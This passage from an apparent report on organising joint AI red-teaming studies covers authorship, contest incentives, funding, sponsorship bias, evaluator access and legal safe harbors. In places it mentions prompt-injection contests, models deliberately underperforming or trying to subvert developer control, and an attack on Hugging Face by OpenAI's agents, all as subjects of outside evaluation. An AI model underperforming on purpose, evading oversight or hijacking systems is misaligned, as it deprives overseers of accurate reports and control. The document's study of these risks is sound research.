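1. people who designed the study, analyzed the data or provided software or resources, and also helped write the paper
2. people with major roles in validation, administration or writing
3. the laboratories that collected the data, along with translators
4. supervisors, with the network's founder last

Names in the first tier appeared in order of contribution, and those in the other tiers were mostly alphabetical. The agreement named the people in the first two tiers for each paper, so a laboratory that signed up to collect data knew roughly where its members' names would appear. This prevents arguments but gives the laboratory little reason to do more than the minimum. The second tier is a useful precedent for red-teaming because the Accelerator ranks major validation work above data collection, and reproducing a break is a kind of validation.

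ManyBabies 1 had 149 authors, listed alphabetically except for the two project leads, who came first and last. To stop laboratories from padding the list, the organizers normally allowed each laboratory that mainly collected data only two authors, its head and a trainee. Byers-Heinlein and colleagues report some exceptions, for example when a trainee had to be replaced. A red-teaming site with five attackers would need a similar exception, or three of them would not be listed as authors. The authors recorded their roles in a shared spreadsheet near the end of the project, but Byers-Heinlein and colleagues suggest recording them during the work.

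The ManyBabies paper lists the ManyBabies Consortium as its author. A group name emphasizes the collective effort, but members can lose credit. Baumgartner, Alessandroni and colleagues (2023) report in *How to build up big team science* that some researchers' institutions and funders ignore a paper unless the researcher's own name is on the byline, and that databases often fail to connect members to a group's paper. Many of their collaborations have therefore gone back to very long lists of names. ManyOtters' *Authorship Guidelines* put the group's name first, followed by the individuals in alphabetical order. Under these guidelines, anyone can challenge a colleague's claim to authorship, and the project's leaders can withdraw authorship.

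Particle physicists have used alphabetical author lists for much longer, and one of their papers on the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors. The people who build and calibrate a detector sign the papers alongside the people who analyze the data, since the experiment can't produce results without them. The *Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)* (2008), from an international physics body, acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can judge an individual physicist mainly by a publication list. Other fields may not make that allowance. Alphabetical order is also common in economics, and *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship* cites evidence that economists with surnames early in the alphabet are more likely to get tenure in top departments.

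### Are contributors satisfied?

Early-career particle physicists mostly accept their own collaborations' rules. In the *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (2024), they rated the fairness of their group's publication policy and of its choice of conference speakers at an average of 3.9 each on a five-point scale. They were much less convinced that common citation measures fairly reflected their work (2.5), and they rated their recognition slightly higher within their group (3.4) than in the wider field (3.1). So a fair internal policy does not guarantee recognition outside the collaboration. Speaking slots may help, because a talk puts one person's name on a shared result.

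Some ManyBabies researchers said mentors and peers had initially discouraged them from joining because of the risk to their careers. The project took time away from their own research. The guaranteed publication partly made up for this, because a junior researcher's own risky experiment may never produce one. The consortium has since grown to more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. This growth suggests that many people find the terms acceptable, but it is weak evidence about those who left or never joined.

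Evidence about researchers in poorer countries is weaker and comes mostly from organizers. Baumgartner and colleagues say that researchers from under-represented regions are especially likely to gain little from a paper published under a group name, but they don't give numbers.

A project can offer contributors more than a place in the author list by letting them lead their own papers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Insights to Guide Big-Team Science Projects*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel describes a 255-author study in which every co-author could propose a preregistered analysis and use the data before outsiders could. The dataset led to more than 50 further publications. Van Bavel thinks this is particularly valuable for researchers at institutions with few resources, though he says such institutions may not support side projects. Disputes over authorship still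 arose in each of his large projects. In a red-teaming study, a site could, for example, lead a paper on attacks in its own language if it can do so without publishing working attacks.

### Why security rewards discourage checking

In a bug bounty, a company pays outside security researchers who report flaws in its products. It usually pays only the first person to report each flaw and closes later reports as duplicates. Researchers can also earn a place on a leaderboard or be named in the flaw's CVE record, its entry in a standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The CVE format already has separate labels for people who found a flaw, reported it or verified the fix.

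Paying only for the first report makes sense for a company, which needs to hear about a flaw once and as soon as possible. But duplicates are valuable to a study. If five people find the same flaw independently, it is probably easy to find, and researchers need the overlap between teams to estimate how many flaws remain.

First-finder prizes also discourage sharing. Suppose an attacker has half of a working attack and a 30% chance of finishing it before the deadline. If they share it, the chance that somebody finishes rises to 80%, but their own chance of being first falls to 20%. The attacker therefore does better by keeping it secret, even though this is much worse for the study. If the finisher had to split the prize equally with whoever supplied the idea, sharing would earn the attacker 50% of a prize on average (20% plus half of the other 60%), compared with 30% for keeping it secret.

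Rewarding the number of breaks creates a different problem, because the easiest way to get another break is to reword the last one. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks from the late-2025 contest's data, but only when the text, model and scenario were all identical, so changing one character made an attack count as new. Their largest group of near-identical attacks still had 63 members. Counting each combination of model and scenario only once, as the spring contest's leaderboard seems to have done, limits the repetition, but it still rewards people for trying one successful template everywhere instead of looking for a second.

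Neither kind of prize gives contestants a reason to check whether someone else's attack works. After the late-2025 contest, the organizers themselves had to rerun the attacks, many of which failed.

Failed attempts are most likely to go unrecorded in bounty programs. A researcher who spends a month on a product and finds nothing has nothing to submit, so the company can't distinguish a secure product from one that few people have tested. Contests preserve more failed attempts because the platform records every attempt made on it. The late-2025 contest recorded about 263,000 attempts that didn't lead to a confirmed break, though its logs omit whatever contestants tried elsewhere and abandoned.

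### Who became an author of the contest paper?

The paper on the late-2025 contest has 31 authors. Nine are from Gray Swan, five are from CAISI or UK AISI, and the other 17 work for Meta (11), Anthropic (3) or OpenAI (3), which all had models in the contest. The statement of contributions doesn't mention the 464 contestants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes, an average of about $86 each.

Many contestants may have preferred prize money to authorship. Cooke says that some graphic designers who work with his laboratory will accept authorship when he can't pay them, while others have no interest in it and need the money. But a handful of contestants wrote most of the widely reusable attacks, which are one of the paper's main findings. Many laboratories would at least discuss authorship for a contribution like that. A joint study could invite its most important attackers to review the manuscript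 and become authors, under a pseudonym if the journal allows it, and let them keep their prizes.

The statement describes what each organization did but not what each person did, so a reader can't tell what any of Meta's 11 authors contributed. Gray Swan ran the contest, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design and the paper. Meta helped develop scenarios and advised on hosting its own model, SecAlign, while OpenAI gave feedback on the paper. The two government institutes commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. If OpenAI's authors only gave feedback on the paper, they would not meet the medical journals' standard for authorship.

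Developers of the tested models have useful knowledge, such as how people deploy their agents. But a developer that helps write the scenarios could steer them toward things its model handles well, and its staff will know the test in advance. There is no sign that any developer steered the scenarios. Meta had the most co-authors, yet its model belongs to a group that the paper describes as generally less robust. Still, Anthropic proposed the contest and its models did best, while Google had no co-authors and its model did worst. The ranking would be more convincing if a team that included no developers' employees reproduced it with new scenarios.

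Co-authorship can also give a developer influence over the text. If every author must approve the final manuscript, one company's employees can delay an unwelcome finding by withholding their approval. Coles and colleagues propose that co-authors shouldn't have to agree with everything in a paper and that journals should publish dissenting opinions alongside it. A team of psychologists with opposing views adopted this rule for the Many Smiles Collaboration. Their disagreements were small enough to describe in the main text, but Coles and colleagues say the rule reassured people that they would get credit whether or not they agreed.

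The same rule would suit target developers, who could publish an objection but not block the paper. Their employees should become authors only if they did substantial work, and the paper should say what each of them did. They should have no part in judging attacks or analyzing the results.

### Reward rules and how to game them

A joint study can reward more than discovery, but people could exploit every rule it might adopt.

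| What earns the reward | How people could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to find a flaw | Hide unfinished work, or report one flaw as several | Split the prize with whoever supplied the idea, and have an adjudicator group reports by flaw |
| The number of breaks | Reword one attack hundreds of times | Cap the reward for each flaw |
| Reproducing a break | Pick easy ones, or trade confirmations with friends | Assign breaks at random and reward either result |
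| Writing scenarios | Submit many similar ones, or build in a weakness to exploit later | Review them first, and bar writers from attacking their own |
| A documented null result | Make a few lazy attempts and stop | Mix in scenarios with known weaknesses |
| Finishing an assigned share of the work | Do the bare minimum | Inspect a random sample of logs |

Everyone who tries to reproduce a break should make the same number of attempts, report them all, and get the same credit however often the attack worked. If only successful reproductions earned credit, people would quietly retry until the attack worked. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries, so many unreliable attacks would look confirmed.

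Null results are harder to reward because a lack of breaks can mean a secure agent or a lazy attacker. Scenarios with known weaknesses help distinguish the two. If competent attackers break a certain kind of scenario 90% of the time, and attempts are independent, a competent team that tries has a 0.1% chance of failing on three of them. A team that fails on all three has either been very unlucky or isn't trying. The organizers have to keep secret which scenarios these are and replace them regularly, or teams will learn to work hard only on those.

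Scenario writers need a reward that doesn't depend on how many breaks their scenario produces. Otherwise they will make the scenario too easy to break. Paying more for scenarios that nobody breaks is no better, because an impossible task would always earn the most.

Authorship should probably depend on finishing an assigned share of the work, including some reproductions and some attacks on scenarios where breaks are unlikely. A site would then earn authorship whether it found forty breaks or none. The organizers can also offer prize money for new flaws, for attackers who care more about money than authorship. They should write these rules down before anyone starts, but leave room to change them. Cooke has seen rigid authorship guidelines effectively kill a paper, and plans change when one person ends up doing another's work.

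## Who pays, and what does the money change?

Authorship and prizes can reward people for a few weeks of work, but engineers and coordinators need salaries for as long as a joint study lasts. Psychologists have run their largest collaborations mostly without such salaries, and the organizers of attack contests get much of their contestants' time for free. Outside funders can pay for this work, but doing so gives them some influence, especially over which questions researchers ask.

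### Volunteers and one large grant

The Psychological Science Accelerator (PSA) began in 2017 with almost no income. *How should we fund the PSA?* (Forscher and IJzerman, 2021) reports that by January 2021 the network's members had written 12 funding proposals, requesting about $12.9 million in total, and had received $163,252. Five proposals succeeded, but four of those brought in only $13,252 in total, for expenses such as server hosting. The fifth paid for a researcher at a French university who gave the network about half their time. Most of the shortfall came from one rejected proposal for €10 million, which had taken years to prepare.

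Volunteers did the administration. Forscher and IJzerman (2020), in *The financial cost of the PSA’s vision*, counted 115 roles and assumed that each took five hours a week, for a total of 29,900 hours a year. Even at the US minimum wage, that would cost $216,775. Coles (2022), in *2022 End of Year Update*, estimated 231 to 410 hours a month, worth at most $98,400 a year at $20 an hour. The first estimate has at least six times as many hours as the second. They may cover different tasks, but the gap suggests that even the people running the network had only a rough idea of how much work it took.

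The Psychological Science Accelerator's large grant came from the John Templeton Foundation, a US philanthropy, which awarded it nearly $1 million in 2021. The network's *PSA John Templeton Foundation Grant Info Sheet* gives a budget of $977,068 from July 2022 to June 2025 for four studies and three full-time staff. That is about $244,000 per study, of which only $40,000 was for data collection. The participating laboratories also contributed unpaid work, so the full cost was higher. The network also won a €200,000 prize in 2022, and Stanford University paid for its director's time, according to the Einstein Foundation's *Psychological Science Accelerator*.

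The network has lasted longer than the grant, though its studies have been slow. Eftekhari (2026) lists three Templeton studies in *2026-August*, more than a year after the grant's planned end. One had a manuscript, one was in final edits, and one was still being analyzed. The fourth planned study isn't on the list. But the network had just had another paper accepted and was recruiting new leaders, and its latest call for studies had produced four new projects, as Eftekhari (2026) reported in *2026-January*.

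The Psychological Science Accelerator's public account, the *PSA Financial Collective*, shows about $373,000 raised and the same amount paid out. Some $166,000 of that went out in a single transfer naming the PsySci Accelerator Society, so the network probably moved that money to a new legal home rather than spending it.

### Tired volunteers and unequal sites

Other collaborations have similar problems. In an update on the fundraising platform Open Collective, ManyBabies called a lack of continuous funding its "obvious challenge". For *The Advantage of Big Team Science*, Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 32 experienced project managers to rate how often 75 possible problems occur and how severe they are, using four-point scales. For funding, the most common answer was the maximum on both scales, as it was for missed deadlines and the difficulty of keeping track of changes.

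These are insiders' views. Most contributors to the exercise also co-wrote the paper, and Vaidis became one of the Accelerator's associate directors in December 2025, according to Eftekhari (2025), in *2025-December*. Still, the managers know where work accumulates. Vaidis and colleagues point out that a bigger team doesn't necessarily mean less work for each member, because every new site adds translation, compliance checks and coordination. A bigger team can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else will do a job. Forscher and IJzerman were worried that the most active volunteers would burn out and that an overstretched team would make serious mistakes.

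Relying on volunteers also restricts who can take part. In the Accelerator's 2020–2021 count, 90% of the people in administrative roles were in North America or Western Europe. Money can help, but sending it abroad can be complicated. Vaidis and colleagues mention legal complications when a laboratory spends funds that a lead team won in another country, and ethics-review fees high enough to keep some laboratories out. Organizers of a joint agent study should therefore find out early which sites need their fees and model usage paid, and how to pay those sites legally.

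There is less evidence that projects collapse when a grant ends. Vaidis and colleagues consider the lead team's departure the greatest risk to a project, and they give funding as only one of several reasons for it. The surveyed managers rated such departures as uncommon but extremely severe. But most of them had led their projects to completion, so the survey probably missed many failures.

The Accelerator's experience suggests that delay is more common than collapse. For red-teaming, delay may be almost as bad, because a report published even a year late may describe a model that hardly anyone uses.

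### What a joint agent study has to buy

The budget below is for a one-year study in which ten sites attack three agents. It assumes 60 expert attackers make 500 attempts each, or 30,000 in total. Another 30,000 runs cover pilots, comparisons without an attack, and repeats of successful attacks. The prices are illustrative assumptions, not quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Two full-time staff at $120,000 each | $240,000 |
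| Engineering | Three engineers at $200,000 each | $600,000 |
| Security | One engineer at $200,000, plus $50,000 for outsiders to test the containment | $250,000 |
| Expert attackers | 60 people for 40 hours at $100 an hour | $240,000 |
| Site costs | $20,000 per site for ethics review, equipment and local staff | $200,000 |
| Human judging | 1,100 hours at $60 an hour | $66,000 |
| Model usage | 60,000 runs at $1 each, including the judge model | $60,000 |
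| Reserve | 15% of the above | $248,400 |
| **Total** | | **$1,904,400** |

The judging hours are based on the judge model flagging a break in 3.5% of the 30,000 attempts, or about 1,050 transcripts. Another 950 chosen at random bring the total to 2,000. Two people spend 15 minutes on each transcript, and disputes take another 100 hours. The two coordinators would supply a little over 300 hours a month, within the range Coles estimated for the whole Accelerator.

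The total is about eight times the cost of a Templeton study, mainly because this budget covers work that psychologists often do for free or don't need. Coordination, engineering and security make up about two-thirds of the cost before the reserve, and most of that spending would be necessary even with half as many attempts.

Two of the smaller items, tokens and attackers' pay, could grow a lot. UK AISI's joint cybersecurity tests allowed agents 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At $3 per million tokens, a run that used the full allowance would cost $7.50, and 60,000 such runs would cost $450,000. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they may charge more than $100 an hour. Doubling their pay would add $240,000 before the reserve.

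A second study would be cheaper, at about $1.4 million if half of the engineering and security work carried over. This is a good reason to fund the infrastructure for several years, but Forscher and IJzerman found that most grants pay for projects, which look less risky to funders because they end after a few years. A group that has to win a new project grant for each study may end up paying to build the same infrastructure, such as a simulated inbox, more than once.

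### Who pays for red-teaming now?

Developers and governments pay for many of the contest prizes. UK AISI was the main sponsor of the spring 2025 contest, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories helped bring the prizes to $171,800, according to Gray Swan. The late-2025 contest offered $40,000. Kahn reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI provided the $300,000 for the October 2026 contest.

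Prize contests are a very cheap way to get attacks. The spring contest paid less than $3 per break and about 10 cents per attempt. Only 161 of almost 2,000 contestants won any money, and the top ten took about 31% of it. If each of the 1.8 million attempts took a person one minute, contestants worked 30,000 hours for an average of less than $6 an hour, below the US minimum wage. Some may have automated their attempts, and many presumably enjoyed the contest or hoped for a job (the top ten got fast-tracked interviews). But a contest depends on unpaid work about as much as the Accelerator does. Prize money also doesn't cover the cost of the scenarios, the platform or the judging.

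Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, which has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The company doesn't give the amounts. It says it attached no conditions because it doesn't want to steer the research toward product requirements or fixed deliverables. The lack of conditions is good for independence, but it makes the gifts a poor way to fund a shared protocol, since the laboratories may well do unrelated work. A joint study could ask them to commit part of their gifts to common scenarios.

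Government institutes have more reason to pay for work that nobody wants to sponsor, such as checking other people's results. UK AISI did some of this by handling the spring contest's appeals. But public budgets change with politics. In May 2026, a US House committee approved a spending bill that would cut funding for federal science agencies, though by less than the president had requested, according to COSSA's *Volume 45 Issue 10* (2026).

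A philanthropic foundation can pay for staff, as Templeton did, and has no model of its own being tested. Companies can also pool their money. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million in initial funding, which would cover about five studies of the size budgeted above.

Institutions could also pay a fee to join. Forscher and IJzerman point out that researchers often can't donate grant money but can usually spend it on a membership fee, so fees could raise money that a fundraising appeal can't. The Accelerator had not charged membership fees when they wrote, partly out of concern that fees would drive away members with fewer resources. Waivers would help those members. The Accelerator charged $60 for its first conference but waived the fee for most attendees, and it raised only $3,720 in fees.

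### Do payers shape the findings?

Medicine offers the best evidence on sponsorship bias. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

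Drug trials that compare rival products are closer to a contest between AI models. In 2006, Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favored the sponsor's own drug. Rival companies' trials therefore sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same two drugs. A sponsor can get this result without falsifying anything, by choosing a dose of the rival drug or a measure of success that favors its own.

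Red-teaming allows similar choices. In the late-2025 contest, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about twice as large when a break counted only if it was hidden from the user. A developer that helped pay for a study could sincerely argue for whichever definition of a break suited its model.

Contests have some protection against sponsorship bias that drug trials often lack, because several developers' models are tested on the same scenarios and contestants don't know which model they are attacking. Nobody seems to have measured this bias in AI red-teaming, and the published rankings can't show whether it exists. In the spring contest, the eight models with the lowest attack success rates all came from Anthropic or OpenAI, which were both co-sponsors. That could reflect bias, or the heavy investment both companies have made in making their models resist attacks. Two of OpenAI's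 smaller models came 16th and 19th out of 22, despite the company's sponsorship.

A bigger concern is that Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. All seven ranked between 9th and 18th. It isn't known whether those developers were sponsors, or whether they had seen their scores before they asked. If a developer can see its score before deciding whether to be named, the published ranking will make the industry look better than it is, even if every number in it is correct.

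Sponsors of the spring contest also received the full set of attacks, to help them test their next models. This probably makes those models safer, but it could also give sponsors an advantage in the next contest over developers that hadn't paid. Their models might have become harder to attack in general, or only with the tricks that this group of contestants prefers. A study could avoid the problem by giving every developer whose model is tested the same data on the same day.

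The organizer's other income matters too. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies it publicly ranks. Forscher and IJzerman warned that, in their own field, selling services can create conflicts of interest and a successful service can take over a nonprofit's mission. There is no evidence that Gray Swan has adjusted a result for a client, but a joint study would be more convincing if its coordinators had no contracts with the developers whose models it tests.

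Funders probably have the most influence over the choice of topics. Templeton limited its grant to subjects that matched its own priorities, and the studies it funded made up three of the ten projects in the Accelerator's August 2026 newsletter. The October 2026 contest was about indirect prompt injection, which developers want to fix because it stops customers from trusting agents. They have less reason to sponsor a contest on whether a shopping agent favors its developer's business partners. Judging attacks carefully would not make up for leaving such a topic unfunded.

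### Safeguards and their limits

Pooling money from several payers makes it harder for any one of them to get its way. Suppose no payer may contribute more than a quarter of the $1.9 million budget. If one objects to a finding and leaves, the study still has about $1.4 million, enough to finish a smaller version. But pooling helps mainly when the payers' interests conflict. If every payer is a developer, they all benefit from reports that agents are safe enough to sell. The pool therefore needs payers with no model in the test, such as governments and foundations. Governments have their own interests, including in how their national companies perform, so it would be better to include more than one government.

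Multi-year funding means the organizers don't have to please a funder every year. It works best if the money lasts longer than the data collection. The Accelerator expected to collect data for one of its Templeton studies until about April 2026, ten months after the grant's planned end. An agent study should set aside money for analysis and corrections at the start, in an account that the engineers can't draw on when the scenarios run late. People who hope for a renewal may still become careful about what they say in the last year of funding.

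Denying payers a veto over topics is harder, because they like to know what they are funding. The Accelerator found that funders hesitated to support it without knowing the specific studies. In the Templeton agreement, the foundation set the broad subjects and the network chose the studies through its own open call. A joint red-teaming study could use the same arrangement, with a developer paying for work on office agents, for example, while an independent committee picks the scenarios and the forbidden outcomes. The committee could also reserve a fifth of the money for questions that no payer has proposed, so that neglected topics still get studied.

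A payer can still decline to contribute again. Unrestricted gifts have the same weakness, since a laboratory that publishes something embarrassing about Microsoft's products keeps its gift but may wonder whether it will get another. The organizers can at least publish each payer's share, the conditions attached and the topics it asked for, including any the committee turned down. Outsiders could then check whether the studies that found the most breaks had more trouble getting funded again.

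## Who gets access, and who controls what is published?

A developer can shape a study's findings without funding it, because it decides which model versions outsiders may test and often has a say in what they publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work inside the companies, and the terms are now largely public. University researchers mostly rely on ordinary accounts, which the developer can close.

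### What each level of access can show

| What the tester gets | What the tester can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | An ordinary attacker could break the agent as sold | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped a failed attack |
| A released model with filters off or its reasoning visible | Which layer failed, and sometimes why | How the company uses its models internally |
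| An unreleased version | A problem exists before customers are exposed to it | Whether the final version has the same problem |
| The model's weights (the numbers that define it) | Others can repeat the test on exactly the same model | How the developer's own service, with its added protections, would behave |
| Company systems and staff | Whether the company's safety claims match its records | Whether readers should agree, if the evidence is confidential |

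Testers can usually show that a vulnerability exists using only the public product. If an ordinary customer can get a browser agent to leak its user's mail, so can a criminal. Failed attacks are harder to interpret from outside, because a filter may have stopped them rather than the model itself. The organizers of the late-2025 injection contest asked vendors to switch off their filters, but a university team with a normal account can't switch them off.

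OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the deeper access that the company gave some evaluators of GPT-5. They received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved before its release), versions with fewer safeguards, or the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). An evaluator who reads this reasoning may notice that a model is deliberately underperforming, which its answers alone might not show.

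Even early checkpoints don't show how a company supervises the models it runs internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the example still supports the conclusion.

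A joint study of released agents needs less access than that. Nobody has to read the developer's internal messages to measure how often a malicious email hijacks an office agent. But the study must test the whole agent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out a better scaffold can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also says reproducing a test may require the model's weights, which the leading American companies rarely release for their best models.

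### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the closest arrangement so far. In October 2026, the company began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

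A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, with different jobs:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's internal alignment tests.
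- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analyzing what happens inside models during training.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, though the detailed terms vary. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

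Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Other companies could easily adopt this reporting rule, and readers would then know where an evaluator was unable to look.

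A more worrying term is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read it. But the public could still see a reassuring report on released models while a serious problem in an internal one stays confidential.

Critics say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve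 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though it will publish some of them.

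The program also does little to replicate findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants different assessors to take different parts of its safety argument according to their expertise. This makes sense for coverage, but if Transluce misjudges an alignment test, none of the other three assessors has the job of catching the mistake.

### What happens when a company can redact

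A right to redact matters only if a company uses it, and the formal terms don't reliably show how often that happens. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed, for METR, one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic could have removed anything from the review or blocked its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

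Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

The contrast is most likely due to the depth of access. The first review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the second drew on extensive confidential data, so there was much more to remove. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore publish a smaller share of their evidence.

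METR did keep two useful rights, to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material and to publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learn that a well-informed outsider disagrees with the company, but they don't learn enough to decide who is right.

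One remedy is to have the evaluator review the redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Another remedy is to give the same confidential evidence to two evaluators who write separate reports. Agreement between the reports would reassure readers who can't see the evidence, provided neither evaluator read the other's draft.

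OpenAI's earlier contracts were stricter than its current pilots. Under excerpts it published in November 2025, some evaluators needed written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. Another excerpt exempted noncommercial research on model versions that were already public. Institutions that jointly test only released agents may therefore keep much more control over their report.

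Several companies can also take part in one confidential exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR says that, apart from what it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So rival developers will sometimes give the same outsider access, which is the hardest condition to meet in a joint study of unreleased models.

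### Rivals and auditors

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted attacks well and that OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude on alignment. Anthropic said such tests work better when organizations compare findings, because no single team can explore every useful scenario.

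A rival has the expertise to run difficult tests on a model and little reason to flatter it. But each company chose its own tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Each also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Anthropic's report is more credible because it includes a good result for OpenAI's o3.

A developer can also lose access to a rival's models. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

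The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could make outside scrutiny more routine. Anthropic says the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know what standards to audit against.

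In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Her objection is weaker for agent hijacking, where an auditor can check a log to see whether a file left the network. But an auditor who certifies a low break rate still has to choose the attackers, the budget and the judge, and there is no agreed standard for those choices.

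### The legal risk for university testers

Researchers who have no contract with an AI company often use the same techniques as criminals, and the company's abuse-detection software may not distinguish between them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI companies' terms of service often forbid the techniques that safety research requires. A company can enforce these terms by closing a researcher's account. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Marcus and Southen describe how Midjourney banned Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films.

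Lawsuits are probably less likely than account closures, but they would cost researchers much more. In the United States, a company might sue under laws against unauthorized computer access or bypassing technical protections. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to research on, for example, biased or harmful text.

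Longpre and colleagues asked companies not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor), and not to close their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbor). A company could keep criminals from claiming the same protection by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or by offering an independent appeal to anyone it suspends.

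Account closures could also bias a joint study. If a company automatically suspends accounts that send many successful attacks, the best attackers would lose access first, and the pooled break rate would fall even though the agent hadn't become any safer. The coordinators should get written permission for every site before testing begins, and report any suspension along with the number of breaks the site had found by then.

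Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. In 2024, Anthropic began a bounty program for jailbreaks that work across many topics, and in 2025, OpenAI started one for biological risks. Neither gave general permission to test, because both began with selected researchers. OpenAI's also required a nondisclosure agreement. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. A university team that wants to attack agents from five developers may still have to read five sets of terms and negotiate with each company.

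### From report to publication

Security researchers usually publish flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the company acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the problem. The two sides then agree on a deadline for a fix, often 90 days. When the deadline passes, the finder publishes, whether or not the company has finished the fix.

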